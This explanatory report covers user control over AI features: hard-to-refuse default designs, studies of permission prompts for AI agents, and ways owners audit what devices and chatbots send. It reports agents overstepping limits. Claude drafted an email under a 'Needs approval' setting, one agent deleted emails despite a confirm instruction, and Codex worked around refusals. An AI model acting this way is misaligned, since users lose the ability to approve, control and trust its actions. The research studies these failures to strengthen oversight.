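- Snapchat kept its AI chatbot at the top of the list of conversations, above the user's friends, and users couldn't remove it.
- The search engine Qwant placed a large AI-generated answer above the ordinary results, so people had to scroll further to reach them.
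- Adobe's Acrobat Reader offered the same assistant in two toolbars, the menu bar and a pop-up tip, and again when the user selected some text.

Other features were on by default. The sports app Strava introduced AI comments on users' activities without a way to turn them off. YouTube started dubbing videos automatically, and as far as the researchers could tell, viewers could turn this off only for one video at a time.

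Some designs made it impossible to refuse permanently. Apps often offered "maybe later" or "ignore for the moment" instead of "no", and Google Play let users turn off an AI feature only temporarily. New databases in Notion came with an AI summary field. Users could delete the other fields, but the menu for the summary only let them "ignore" it. Companies made the settings that protect users' data much less prominent. On the social network X, for example, users had to take five steps to stop the company from training AI on their personal data.

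These designs make several of the earlier mistakes more likely. A person who taps "maybe later" may think they have refused for good. Someone who removes one of an assistant's five buttons may assume the others are gone too. People who see frequent pop-ups also learn to close messages about AI without reading them, including any that offer a real choice.

Beignon and colleagues looked for examples of companies pushing AI, so their collection can't show how common this is, and they deliberately give no percentages. They didn't test how users respond. They also object to the growth of AI on environmental grounds, and some of what they describe, such as a banner for a new function, is how software companies advertise almost anything. They don't claim that the designers intended to cause harm. A feature that users can't remove is more serious than a banner, though, because even skilled users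 have to keep it.

### What users say they want

Participants in these studies mostly asked for modest changes. Those in the 2017 phone study wanted default features grouped in a single menu. Half of the people in the website study suggested putting privacy controls in the account settings. Eleven of the 15 Apple users wanted Apple to be more open about which settings are on by default and what data it collects as a result.

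Users may also want a say in how an AI assistant behaves. Much of that behavior depends on the system prompt, a set of instructions that a company gives an AI model and that takes priority over what the user types. It can set the model's tone, for instance, or specify which requests to refuse. Most companies keep their system prompts secret, and some instruct the model not to reveal them.

Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, analysed system prompts that companies had published or users had collected, then surveyed 109 people about them. Respondents overwhelmingly wanted companies to be more open about the prompts, and also wanted meaningful control over them. What they considered meaningful depended on which part of the assistant's behaviour was involved.

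Users can have meaningful control without full control, which would mean writing and maintaining the instructions and taking responsibility for any side effects. Someone who wants an assistant to be less flattering, or to stop bringing up their health, needs only a setting for that. However, saying in a survey that you want more control is easier than taking the time to use it, so the answers don't show how many people would change anything.

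### Do people leave settings alone because they don't mind?

Perhaps most people never touch these switches because they like the features or don't care about them. If so, confusing menus would trouble only a small minority. The failures in the experiments would also be weak evidence about everyday life, since the participants were trying to turn things off at a researcher's request.

The number of people who leave a setting unchanged doesn't show how many could find and use it. In 2022, Alisa Frik and colleagues published a survey about smartphone privacy and security settings. Bourdoucen and Lindqvist report that between 38% and 65% of its participants did not block tracking features, such as those for browsing or analytics. They might have been content with tracking, unaware of it or unable to find the setting. *Designing for Privacy* (Egelman, Frik and Bernd, 2021), a progress report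 on the project, says the team examined whether people knew the settings and expected to be able to configure them. But people can be wrong about their own abilities, as the self-described experts in the 2017 study discovered.

The number of people who turn off an AI feature can't tell us how many wanted it off. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 phone owners turn one off. Perhaps only those 100 wanted it off, or perhaps 400 did and only a quarter of them succeeded. The manufacturer would see the same number of opt-outs in both cases, but in the second, 300 people are stuck with a feature they don't want. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to measure what people want separately from what they have done.

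The 2017 phone study goes some way towards this. Ramokapane and colleagues used their interviews and observations to sort the 27 participants by whether they knew about default features and whether they were concerned about privacy:

| | Concerned about privacy | Little concern or awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Knew about default features | 6 | 11 |
| Did not know about them | 4 | 6 |

The best evidence for indifference is the largest group, the 11 people who knew about the features but had little concern. But some of them thought that companies would take their data whatever they did, and others hadn't taken the time to learn what the features meant for their privacy or how to change them. Unlike people who don't mind, those who have given up on protecting their data might use a switch if they trusted it.

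The four people who were concerned but hadn't known about the features quickly changed the settings on their own phones after the tasks. This is evidence that people who leave settings untouched aren't always happy with them.

Failure can also make people sound indifferent. Some participants who couldn't complete a task said they saw no reason to change their settings anyway and had nothing to hide. They may have believed this all along, or they may have said it because they were embarrassed at failing. The researchers also asked for people's views before each task, for example on having their browsing monitored for advertising, so comparing each person's answers before and after could help show which explanation is right.

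*Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook* (2025) used a browser extension to read the privacy settings of 195 users, and a survey to ask what they thought those settings were. Every participant was wrong about at least one setting. Many were wrong about several, often because they expected their settings to be more restrictive than they were. People can't accept a setting if they believe it is set to something else. But they might not object to the real setting, so this study doesn't rule out indifference either.

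A better test for AI features would follow the same people through several steps:

1. Describe the feature in neutral terms and ask whether they want it.
2. Check whether it is on or off on their own device.
3. Ask those whose setting doesn't match their wishes to change it, and watch them try.
4. Offer a randomly chosen half of another such group a single screen on which "on" and "off" are equally easy to choose, and leave the other half with the usual menus.
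5. Check everyone's settings again a few months later.

The fourth step is the most informative. If people who said they didn't want the feature left it on when they could turn it off with one tap, their objection was probably weak. If most of them turned it off, while few of those who had to use the usual menus did, the menus were the obstacle. Changing the default wouldn't separate these two explanations, because people who keep a new default may be just as indifferent, or just as hindered by the menus, as those who kept the old one.

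The system-prompt survey measured what people want, the Facebook study recorded their actual settings, and the laboratory experiments tested whether people could make changes. Together, they show that many people who try to opt out fail, that an untouched setting is poor evidence of consent, and that some people really don't mind the defaults. They don't show how large each group is for any AI feature, because none of them measured both what people wanted and what those same people managed to do.

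Even if most people turn out to be indifferent to these features, that isn't a reason to keep the switches hard to find. They would lose nothing if the features were easier to turn off, since they could ignore the switches.

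## Can people supervise an AI agent by approving its actions?

An off switch is little help to someone who wants an AI agent to book a trip without reading their bank statements. The usual solution is a permission prompt, which protects people only if they read it, understand it and are willing to say no. Phone apps used these prompts long before AI agents existed, so their history offers some guidance.

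### What Android users noticed

In 2011, an Android phone showed a list of permissions, such as "Full Internet access", whenever its owner installed an app. The owner could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues (*Android Permissions*, 2012) tested whether people noticed and understood these lists. They surveyed 308 Android users online, then watched 25 other people install apps on their own phones, without telling them that the study was about security.

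In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The observations gave almost the same figure. Of the 24 people who had installed apps without help before, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten didn't know the list existed. Three of those who didn't look said they used to. About 90% of apps came with such a list, so seeing one gave users little reason to suspect a problem.

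The researchers also gave the survey respondents three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow. On average, people answered 21% correctly, and only eight of 302 (3%) got all three right. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers contained at least one right option. But some mistakes were serious. The permission to call phone numbers appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew it let the app make calls.

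The lists did work for a minority. A fifth of the people in the laboratory study could describe a time they cancelled an installation because of the permissions.

Phones have since moved towards asking for permission when an app needs something, such as the user's location, which makes the request easier to understand. Many AI agents do the same. However, an app does a fairly fixed set of things, while an agent chooses its actions as it goes, so its user can't know in advance what it will ask to do.

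### Three ways to approve an agent's actions

Agents mostly use three permission designs. The user can approve every action, a second AI model can review actions and refer doubtful ones to the user, or the user can set rules in advance.

Suppose someone asks an agent to get them to the airport for an early flight and to let their roommate know. The agent searches their inbox for the booking, orders a ride and sends the message. It also adds travel insurance and reads their bank transactions to help with the trip budget, neither of which they asked for. These actions come from an experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which used all three designs:

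| Agent's action | Did the user ask for it? | User approves each action | Model reviews actions | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox | Yes | Asks | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, as no rule covers it |
| Book a $35 ride | Yes | Asks | Asks | Depends on the rule for spending |
| Message the roommate | Yes | Asks | Goes ahead | Depends on the rule for sending |
| Add $12 insurance | No | Asks | Asks | Depends on the rule for spending |
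| Read bank transactions | No | Asks | Asks | Depends on the rule for private information |

Someone who approves each action answers five prompts. If a model reviews the actions, they answer three and have to trust the model about the other two. With standing rules, the number of prompts depends on which rules they have set to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". The spending rule covers both the ride and the insurance, so the agent buys both under "allow" and neither under "never". Under "ask", the user decides about both later.

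All three designs need software outside the agent's model to enforce the decision. An instruction in the chat isn't enough. One open-source agent deleted a researcher's emails after she had told it to confirm before acting. An agent that can operate the whole screen might even answer the approval prompt itself.

### Testing the three designs

Yan recruited 121 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry, and kept 113 after excluding submissions that failed checks set in advance. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were part of the task, and the other seven went beyond it. Every prompt described the action in plain language and included the recipient and the amount of money, if any. The study took participants about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires.

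Each participant used one design. Participants in the standing-rules group first set a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. In the model-review group, the model had selected before the study which actions needed a prompt, so everyone saw prompts for the same ten actions, including all seven overreach actions. The other eight actions went ahead without a prompt.

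| | User approves each action | Model reviews actions | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach actions carried out per person (out of 7) | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the requested actions went ahead under all three designs.

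The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% compared with approving each action. After adjustment, they saved an estimated 13 seconds, but the confidence interval runs from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost, so they may not have saved any time. The saving would probably grow over weeks of use, because people set the rules only once.

None of the designs worked very well. Even people who had to approve or reject each action individually let through 40% of the overreach. In the model-review group, the model flagged every overreach action, but users still approved 46% of them, so better detection couldn't have helped these users.

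### Why the rules gave weaker protection

The 35 people in the standing-rules group set 140 rules between them. They chose "ask" for 114, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only 10, so most of the rules still required the user to decide each time.

Together, these participants faced 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 go ahead. The other 199 led to a prompt, and people approved 133 of them. Users had therefore personally approved 90% of the 148 overreach actions the agent carried out.

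If the group had approved prompts at the same rate as people who approved each action (40.3%), they would have let through about 80 of the 199. Adding the 15 automatic ones gives 95 out of 245, which means the design would have blocked 61% of overreach, slightly more than approving each action did. The rules themselves were therefore not the problem. People in this group said yes more often when the agent asked, and they did so for all seven actions:

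| Overreach action | User approves each action | Model reviews actions | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
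| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| **All seven** | **40%** | **46%** | **67%** |

The percentages are the share of prompts that people approved.

Overreach may not be a failure if the user approved it. Nearly everyone was happy for the agent to call the airport, and someone who approves the insurance may want it. Without the airport call, approval falls to 32%, 40% and 61%, but the pattern is the same. Some approvals also contradicted what people had told Yan before the task, when asked about similar actions such as an assistant reading their private messages without being asked. People who had answered "never" later received 56 prompts for the matching actions and approved 24 of them.

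Yan's data can't show why this group approved more. Part of the reason may be that the people most opposed to an action had already set "never", so the prompts went to the more relaxed ones. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the overall figures include the actions that "never" rules blocked, and 60% of overreach still got through. The smaller number of prompts isn't a good explanation, since the model-review group had about as many and approved fewer. Perhaps people who have just set four rules feel they have already dealt with the risks and treat the prompts as a formality.

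The choice of "ask" is easier to understand given that the categories were broad and nobody knew what the agent would do later. Setting all four to "never" would have blocked all seven overreach actions, but also six of the 11 requested ones. But no part of the task required private information, so setting that category to "never" would not have blocked any requested actions. Only ten of the 35 people did so, while 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow".

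Yan suggests showing people examples of what a rule would cover before they choose it. An agent could also propose narrower rules based on past decisions, such as always allowing messages to one person. It could also delay actions briefly so the user has time to cancel.

The study was a single-author simulation in which nobody could lose money or data, so participants may have been more relaxed than they would be with their own bank account. It was also too short for people to tire of prompts as they might over months. The three designs differed in several ways, so the results can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

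Another weakness is that Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone because it was too small. The later recruits didn't create the result, since among the 94 valid participants from the first stage, the rules blocked 25 points less overreach than approving each action. But only 16 of those 94 had used the rules.

### What commercial agents allow

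Yan's interfaces worked as promised, but commercial products don't always. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 permission systems that researchers had proposed. They also tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They connected each agent to a Gmail account or a folder where possible, gave it tasks under every available setting, then tried to revoke its access.

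| Agent | Control it offered | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each type of action | Claude sometimes went ahead without a prompt under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork (works on the user's files) | A prompt before it gets access to a folder | Users couldn't revoke the access within the app |
| ChatGPT | A prompt for every action that needs permission | Users couldn't approve anything in advance |
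| ChatGPT agent mode (operates a remote browser) | No permission settings | It used Gmail without them |
| Codex (works on the user's computer) | Prompts, or an optional review by a model | The review covered every tool in a session or none |

The researchers set email drafting to "Needs approval" and then asked Claude to draft an email. Claude created the draft without asking for approval, and a technical log in the browser recorded that none was required. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The only way to ensure that Claude would not draft an email without approval was to block the tool completely.

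A draft does little harm, and the researchers had asked for one. But someone who chooses "Needs approval" expects to give that approval themselves, and most users would never open the log that showed it hadn't come from the user.

In Claude Cowork, a new session starts without the permissions from earlier ones. But old sessions stay in the app's history, and a reopened session still has its earlier access to the folder, including permission to delete files if the user granted it. The researchers found no permanent way to remove this access except through the operating system's own controls, where these exist, or by uninstalling the app.

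Researchers mostly wanted their proposed systems to reduce the user's effort, define rules precisely, and enforce them without relying on an AI model's judgement, but none of the 21 systems fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, while most of the commercial agents did.

Agents change quickly, so some of these findings may be out of date. Michael and Roesner reproduced Claude's behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Their paper cites news from as late as September but doesn't mention a fix. An Anthropic help page lists the same three options for organisations that connect Claude to other services. In *Claude*, a late-July note for software developers, Hartherz (2026) warns that "Needs approval" counts as allowed in auto mode, where a model decides what to approve.

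Some newer controls are more explicit. When Claude works in a group channel and first needs one of a user's connected services, that user can choose "Allow" or "Allow with review". According to Anthropic, "Allow" starts the work in auto mode, and Claude then checks with the user before posting anything that looks sensitive. One click can therefore approve a series of actions, but the user can see that there is an alternative. In Claude's Chrome extension, users can approve a single action or all actions on a website, though Anthropic requires approval for every action on certain sites.

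### How much does expertise help?

If approval prompts fail because ordinary users don't understand them, software professionals should do much better. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 professionals who use AI agents and a survey of 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Most of the agents in the study write and run code, so the prompts often concern commands and files.

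In a survey question that allowed more than one answer, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, about 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee explained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". The researchers also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93% of its prompts. That doesn't prove users are careless, since most requests may be reasonable.

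About 77% of professionals look more closely at requests to change files, delete them or gain higher privileges, and 56% would never give an agent full administrator access. To limit the damage from a bad decision, many run agents in an isolated environment, and some keep backups or a history of every change to their files. An ordinary user who lets an agent post publicly or spend money usually can't reverse the action by restoring an earlier version.

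In the survey, 59% of professionals said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Consumer agents depend on this access. An agent that books trips, for example, can hardly work without it.

Even expert users don't always understand what their agents do. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood, but almost half of the interviewees said they understood only partly or not at all. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and carried on in some other way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

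These results are self-reported, and people probably exaggerate how carefully they read. The volunteers may also have had unusually strong views on permissions. The study suggests that experts are safer mainly because they recognise dangerous requests and prepare for mistakes, and much less because they pay attention to every prompt.

### Designs that ask less often

Many prompts make users choose between "allow once", which means another prompt soon, and "always allow", which can cover far more than they intended. Someone who chooses "always allow" for sending email attachments, for example, has approved sending any file to any recipient.

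*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that lets users approve a limited range of similar actions at once. ConLeash sits between the agent and its tools and describes each action by what the action reads, where the result goes, how sensitive the data is and what the action changes. If an agent wants to email a brochure, the user might allow it to send files from one folder to one recipient. Similar emails then go out without a prompt, but ConLeash asks again if the agent tries to send a file from another folder. Users can also write absolute limits in ordinary language, such as never sending a certain tax form to anyone.

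In a test, 16 people used both ConLeash and a standard interface that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". With ConLeash, 46% of their decisions were "always allow" within a limited scope. With the standard interface, only 13% were "always allow", but each of those covered everything the tool could do. ConLeash approved 42% of the agent's actions automatically, based on earlier decisions. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference. ConLeash also enforced 45 of the 48 limits that participants wrote. The other three failed because of vague wording, such as "don't touch my photos".

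The participants came from university mailing lists and LinkedIn and already used AI agents, nine of them daily, so they were far from typical device owners. Even in this group, only three said they normally read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

The user test also didn't measure how much overreach people blocked. In a separate replay of 50 recorded work sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 times an agent went beyond what the user had approved. The standard "Always Allow" detected none. Claude Code's auto mode stopped six, though it is meant to catch actions that are dangerous in themselves. But when ConLeash detects overreach, it usually shows the user another prompt. Yan's participants received a prompt for most overreach and often approved it, so ConLeash needs a similar test before anyone can say that it protects people better.

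Another approach is to predict the user's answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied what influences people's permission decisions, then built an assistant that predicts future ones. Salerno and colleagues point out that learning from past approvals is risky because they may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a real preference. An assistant that learns from careless approvals would repeat them automatically.

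*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six permission assistants using simulated users. In these simulations, involving the user improved privacy and security, help from the assistant reduced mental effort, and no single design was best in every situation. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, which didn't always suit later cases. Simulated users make it easier to compare many designs, but real people may respond differently.

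Users may also want to control what an AI can see separately from what it can do. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, built an assistant that watches the screen and listens to the user, with one set of controls for what it perceives and another for how far it may step in. Some of the 16 people who tried it left all its inputs on but told it to ask before helping, or to stay silent. They couldn't have made that choice with a single setting for how active the assistant should be.

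### Feeling in control

After the simulated day, Yan asked participants to rate how much they had felt in control. Ratings were high under all three designs and did not differ reliably between them, even though people with standing rules let through about 1.4 more overreach actions on average than people who had to approve each action.

These participants were right in one sense, because they could have blocked every overreach action that led to a prompt, and the agent would have obeyed. But they lacked protection from their own quick decisions, and the rating didn't measure that.

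Even a control that does nothing may reassure people. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a slider that supposedly filtered their Twitter feed by popularity but actually shuffled the posts at random. These people rated their satisfaction about one point higher on a seven-point scale than people with no slider did.

In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy and colleagues repeated the test with 762 people from a representative panel of American adults and found a much smaller effect. Having a slider, working or fake, raised satisfaction very little, and the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points on the same scale. One reason is that only 28% of those who had the fake slider used it. Among those who used it, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. People who saw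 the slider but left it alone felt no more in control. Two smaller experiments with regular Twitter users, most of whom used the slider, also found only a small effect.

Research on choice in general supports the same conclusion. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Some of the experiments involved choices that made no difference, such as picking between lottery tickets with equal chances. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it improved their chances.

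So a useless setting probably doesn't fool many people for long, at least when they can see the results. Reordering a feed has visible effects, but an agent's permission setting mostly works out of sight. Someone who chose "Needs approval" in Claude could easily fail to notice that a prompt was missing. In Yan's experiment, the controls were real, yet people felt equally in control with all three designs even though the results were very different. A company that only asked users how in control they felt would have rated the three designs the same.

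## Can an owner check what an AI feature is doing?

When Claude drafted an email without the approval its settings required, the researchers confirmed it by reading a technical log in the browser. Without a record like that, users can see only what is on the screen, which may not match what the software does. An owner who wants to check an AI feature needs to find out

1. whether it is really off,
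2. what data leaves the device,
3. which companies receive the data, and
4. what those companies keep.

The first is harder to check than it sounds, because a feature that runs entirely on a phone sends nothing, so watching the phone's internet traffic won't reveal whether it is still running. An owner can't check the fourth with any tool at home, because the evidence is on someone else's computer. The available methods mostly help with the second and third.

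An owner can run a simple test without any tools by putting the phone in airplane mode, making sure Wi-Fi is also off, and trying the feature. If it still works, the phone can do the task without a server. The test doesn't prove that the phone works the same way online, or that it won't send a record of the task once it reconnects.

### From a settings menu to reverse engineering

The other methods need more skill. The times in this table are rough estimates for one device.

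| Method | What it shows | What it can't show | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in report | Activity that the manufacturer chose to log | Anything outside the log | A few minutes and, for some reports, the ability to read a data file |
| Home-network monitor | Which servers a device contacts, and when | What the device sends them | An evening, access to the router and perhaps a small spare computer |
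| Interception of encrypted traffic | The content of some requests | Apps that reject interception | Several days for a beginner, a computer and some knowledge of networks |
| Reverse engineering | What the software on the device can do | What happens on the server | Professional skill, and weeks or months |

Apple's report on Apple Intelligence requests is the most specific of the built-in tools. It lists requests to Apple's AI servers and to any outside AI services the owner has connected through Apple Intelligence. On a Mac, the owner can set it to cover the last 15 minutes (the default) or the last seven days. The exported file is in JSON, a text format designed for software, so it looks more like computer code than a summary.

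An empty report is hard to interpret. Staff at 9to5Mac found that all of their reports were empty, and the outlet suggested that they rarely used the features or that their devices were handling the requests locally. heise's *Data protection report for Apple Intelligence is still rare* also describes empty reports and calls the reason unclear. Apple warns that recent requests may be missing if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled. Owners can test the report by generating a picture in Image Playground, which uses Apple's servers, and checking whether the request appears.

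Phones also have more general reports. The iPhone's App Privacy Report shows which apps have recently used the camera, microphone or location, and which internet domains they contacted. Android's privacy dashboard shows when apps used such sensors, but not where the data went. Neither shows what data an app sent. Both organise activity by app, so an AI feature built into the operating system can be hard to pick out.

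### What encryption hides from the owner

At home, a device's Wi-Fi traffic passes through the router, so the owner can monitor it without the manufacturer's help. A device normally has to look up a server's domain name before contacting it. Some routers log these lookups, and free programs such as Pi-hole can log them on a small computer. The log might show that a television contacted a particular advertising company at 8.15 pm. It won't include anything a phone sends over the mobile network, and a device can keep its lookups out of the log by using an encrypted service.

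The log also doesn't show what the television sent. Nearly all apps and devices encrypt their traffic with keys that only the device and the server have. Someone monitoring the connection can see which server the device contacts, when, and roughly how much data passes, but can't read the content. This encryption protects people from strangers on a café's Wi-Fi, but it also stops owners from reading what their own devices send.

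To get around this, the owner can route the traffic through an interception proxy, a program that decrypts the device's data, keeps a copy and encrypts it again for the real server. Normally the device would refuse to connect, because each server has to prove its identity with a signed digital document called a certificate, and the proxy doesn't have a valid one. On a computer or phone, the owner can install an extra certificate that makes the device trust the proxy.

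Certificate pinning blocks this method. An app that uses pinning contains a record of the certificate or key its server should have, and it rejects all others, including the one the owner installed. The app then stops working instead of revealing its data. Pinning is meant to protect users from criminals with fraudulent certificates. To get past it, researchers have to modify the app or the operating system, which takes reverse engineering. Televisions and speakers are often harder still to inspect, because they may have no menu for installing a certificate.

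### Checking a television before and after opting out

Researchers can still learn a lot without reading the content. Many smart televisions have automatic content recognition, which regularly captures what is on the screen and turns it into a digital fingerprint. The manufacturer matches the fingerprint against a library of programmes and adverts to identify what people are watching, then uses this to target advertising. The technology is older than today's generative AI, but owners who turn it off have the same problem checking whether it has stopped.

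In *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues (2024) tested Samsung and LG televisions in the United Kingdom and the United States. They recorded an hour of traffic in each of six situations, such as watching broadcast television, streaming from Netflix or YouTube, and using the television as a laptop screen. They repeated each situation with the user logged in and logged out, and with tracking allowed and refused. These 24 combinations per television produced 96 hours of recordings across both brands and countries.

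Each television connected to a separate computer, which acted as a Wi-Fi access point and saved the traffic. The researchers used smart plugs to turn the sets on and off, and wrote scripts to use Android phones as remote controls.

In the UK, with tracking allowed, the LG television contacted its recognition server every 15 seconds and the Samsung about once a minute. Both were most active during broadcast television and when showing the picture from a laptop or games console, so they can track even someone who uses them only as a screen. Traffic was much lower during Netflix and YouTube, possibly because of agreements with those companies.

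All contact with the recognition servers stopped, for both brands and in both countries, after the researchers opted out of every kind of advertising and tracking. This meant changing 11 settings on the LG and six on the Samsung. According to the researchers, the "viewing information" setting is the one that disables content recognition.

This is good evidence that the opt-outs worked, but the researchers never saw the content of the traffic, and they identified the recognition servers mainly by the letters "acr" in their names. If a television had started sending fingerprints to a server with an unrelated name, they could have missed it. However, independent lists of tracking servers included the ones they found, and no new "acr" servers appeared after the opt-out.

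An owner with a log of domain names could repeat the basic test in an evening by noting the names, opting out and checking whether they stop appearing. The test would be worth running again after a major update.

The most sensitive data a speaker sends is usually speech, which the owner can't read in the traffic either. *Your Echos Are Heard* (Iqbal and colleagues, 2022) therefore studied Amazon's Echo speakers indirectly. The researchers used the speakers in ways that suggested different interests, then compared the adverts and advertisers' bids that followed. They concluded that Amazon used these interactions to target advertising. A list of servers couldn't have shown this, but few households could run such an experiment.

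### What chatbots send to other companies

A chatbot on a website is easier to examine, because the browser handles the text before encrypting it. Anyone can open the developer tools in Chrome and read the browser's requests, but their number makes this difficult. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) counted an average of 540 requests per prompt on 25 general-purpose chatbots. Of these, 118 went to trackers, services that companies use for advertising or to analyse what visitors do.

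Researchers find the important requests by entering a known piece of text and searching for it in the recorded traffic. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots, using accounts created for the study. They decompressed and decoded the traffic, then searched it for the prompt, the conversation's web address, and the account's name and email address.

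Seventeen of the 20 chatbots sent some information to at least one outside company, and 15 sent the conversation's address or another identifier for it. Three of them (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records visits so that a website's operator can replay them. Users couldn't have learned this from the three privacy policies, which named some of the companies that receive data but left out Clarity.

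Seven of the chatbots had a private mode, in which the researchers found no conversation content or user identities going to outside companies. So an ordinary user can reduce this kind of tracking with a click or two, though the notices about private mode mostly describe other benefits, such as shorter storage.

Bekos and colleagues tested 42 chatbots in May 2026, including 17 for health, law or education. They held two conversations with each, because many chatbots create a title only after the first prompt. They found that 21 chatbots sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent the user's exact words. The likely cause is that trackers routinely collect the title of a web page, such as the headline on a news site. A chatbot's page title can be a summary of someone's medical or legal problem. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the title and the user's email address to Meta and ByteDance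 in the same request.

The researchers then used a modified browser to find out which actions triggered the leaks. They ran 85 more sessions, testing five actions separately on each of 17 chatbots: submitting a prompt, switching conversations, deleting a conversation, scrolling and clicking a button.

Even professionals can get different results for the same product. Bekos and colleagues recorded Genspark and ChatOn sending only titles to trackers, and they don't list SeaArt among the chatbots that leaked conversations. The websites may have changed between the two tests, or the researchers may have searched the traffic differently. An audit can also go out of date within weeks. ChatGPT and Grok had removed their trackers before Bekos and colleagues began their second experiment.

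None of these methods can show where data goes after it reaches the chatbot company's server. Researchers at IMDEA Networks, a Spanish research institute, examined ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity in a preliminary report called LeakyLM. They inferred from configuration files that Claude's servers forward some user data, such as email addresses and the web addresses of conversations, to 11 advertising and analytics services if the user accepts non-essential cookies. A browser can't detect this transfer, and an ad blocker can't stop it. The researcher Aniketh Girish said of such tracking that "there is nothing visible in the interface that would tell [users]" (IMDEA Networks, *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think*, 2026).

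The report had no evidence that trackers read anyone's conversations. In *LeakyLM*, the critic ndurner objects that the report sounds more dramatic than its evidence justifies. For ChatGPT and Claude, the report shows that titles, addresses and identifiers reach other companies, but not whole conversations. The objection is fair, because having a conversation's address isn't enough to read it unless the page is public. Grok's conversations, however, were accessible by default to anyone with the link. A fuller study by Oliveira and colleagues, which also covers mobile apps, is due in 2027.

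### How an iPhone checks Apple's servers

An alternative is to let the device check the server. Apple does this with Private Cloud Compute, the system of servers that handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for the device. It relies on attestation, a cryptographic report that proves which software a computer is running. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's original promise that devices will send data only to servers that can prove they run "publicly listed software". The process works roughly like this:

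1. Apple publishes a copy of each version of the software that its servers run.
2. Apple adds the version to a public log. The log's design makes it possible to detect any attempt to change or remove an entry.
3. Before the phone sends a request, it obtains an attestation that identifies the server's software.
4. The phone compares the attestation with the log. If the software isn't listed, the phone refuses to use that server.
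5. If the software is listed, the phone encrypts the request for that server and sends it.
6. The server processes the request, returns the result and keeps no user data.

Suppose someone at Apple secretly installed a version of the server software that saved a copy of every request. It would have a different cryptographic fingerprint from the published version. If Apple left it out of the log, phones would not send it any requests. If Apple added it to the log, outside researchers could examine it and discover the change.

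Apple has also tried to rule out other ways to reach the data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires, among other things, that the company's own staff have no way to bypass the protections, even in an emergency, and that attackers be unable to single out a particular user. If a device detects inconsistencies with the system, Apple may show an alert in the Settings app.

### Who examines the software?

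The phone automatically checks that the server runs a listed version of its software, so the owner needs no skill. But a listed version may contain mistakes that the phone can't detect. Security researchers can look for them by running the server software on their own computers with tools from Apple.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a serious flaw that one of the security company's researchers found this way. The flaw could have undermined the system's privacy protections, and Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. The case is evidence that outsiders can check the system. It also shows that the phone's check isn't enough, because the flaw was in software that Apple had published. Apple has separately commissioned an independent audit of some of the controls it uses when setting up the servers.

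An ordinary owner still has to trust that

- the phone, which also runs Apple's software, performs the check properly,
- the hardware that produces the attestation is secure, and
- someone competent has examined the version in use today, and would speak up about a problem.

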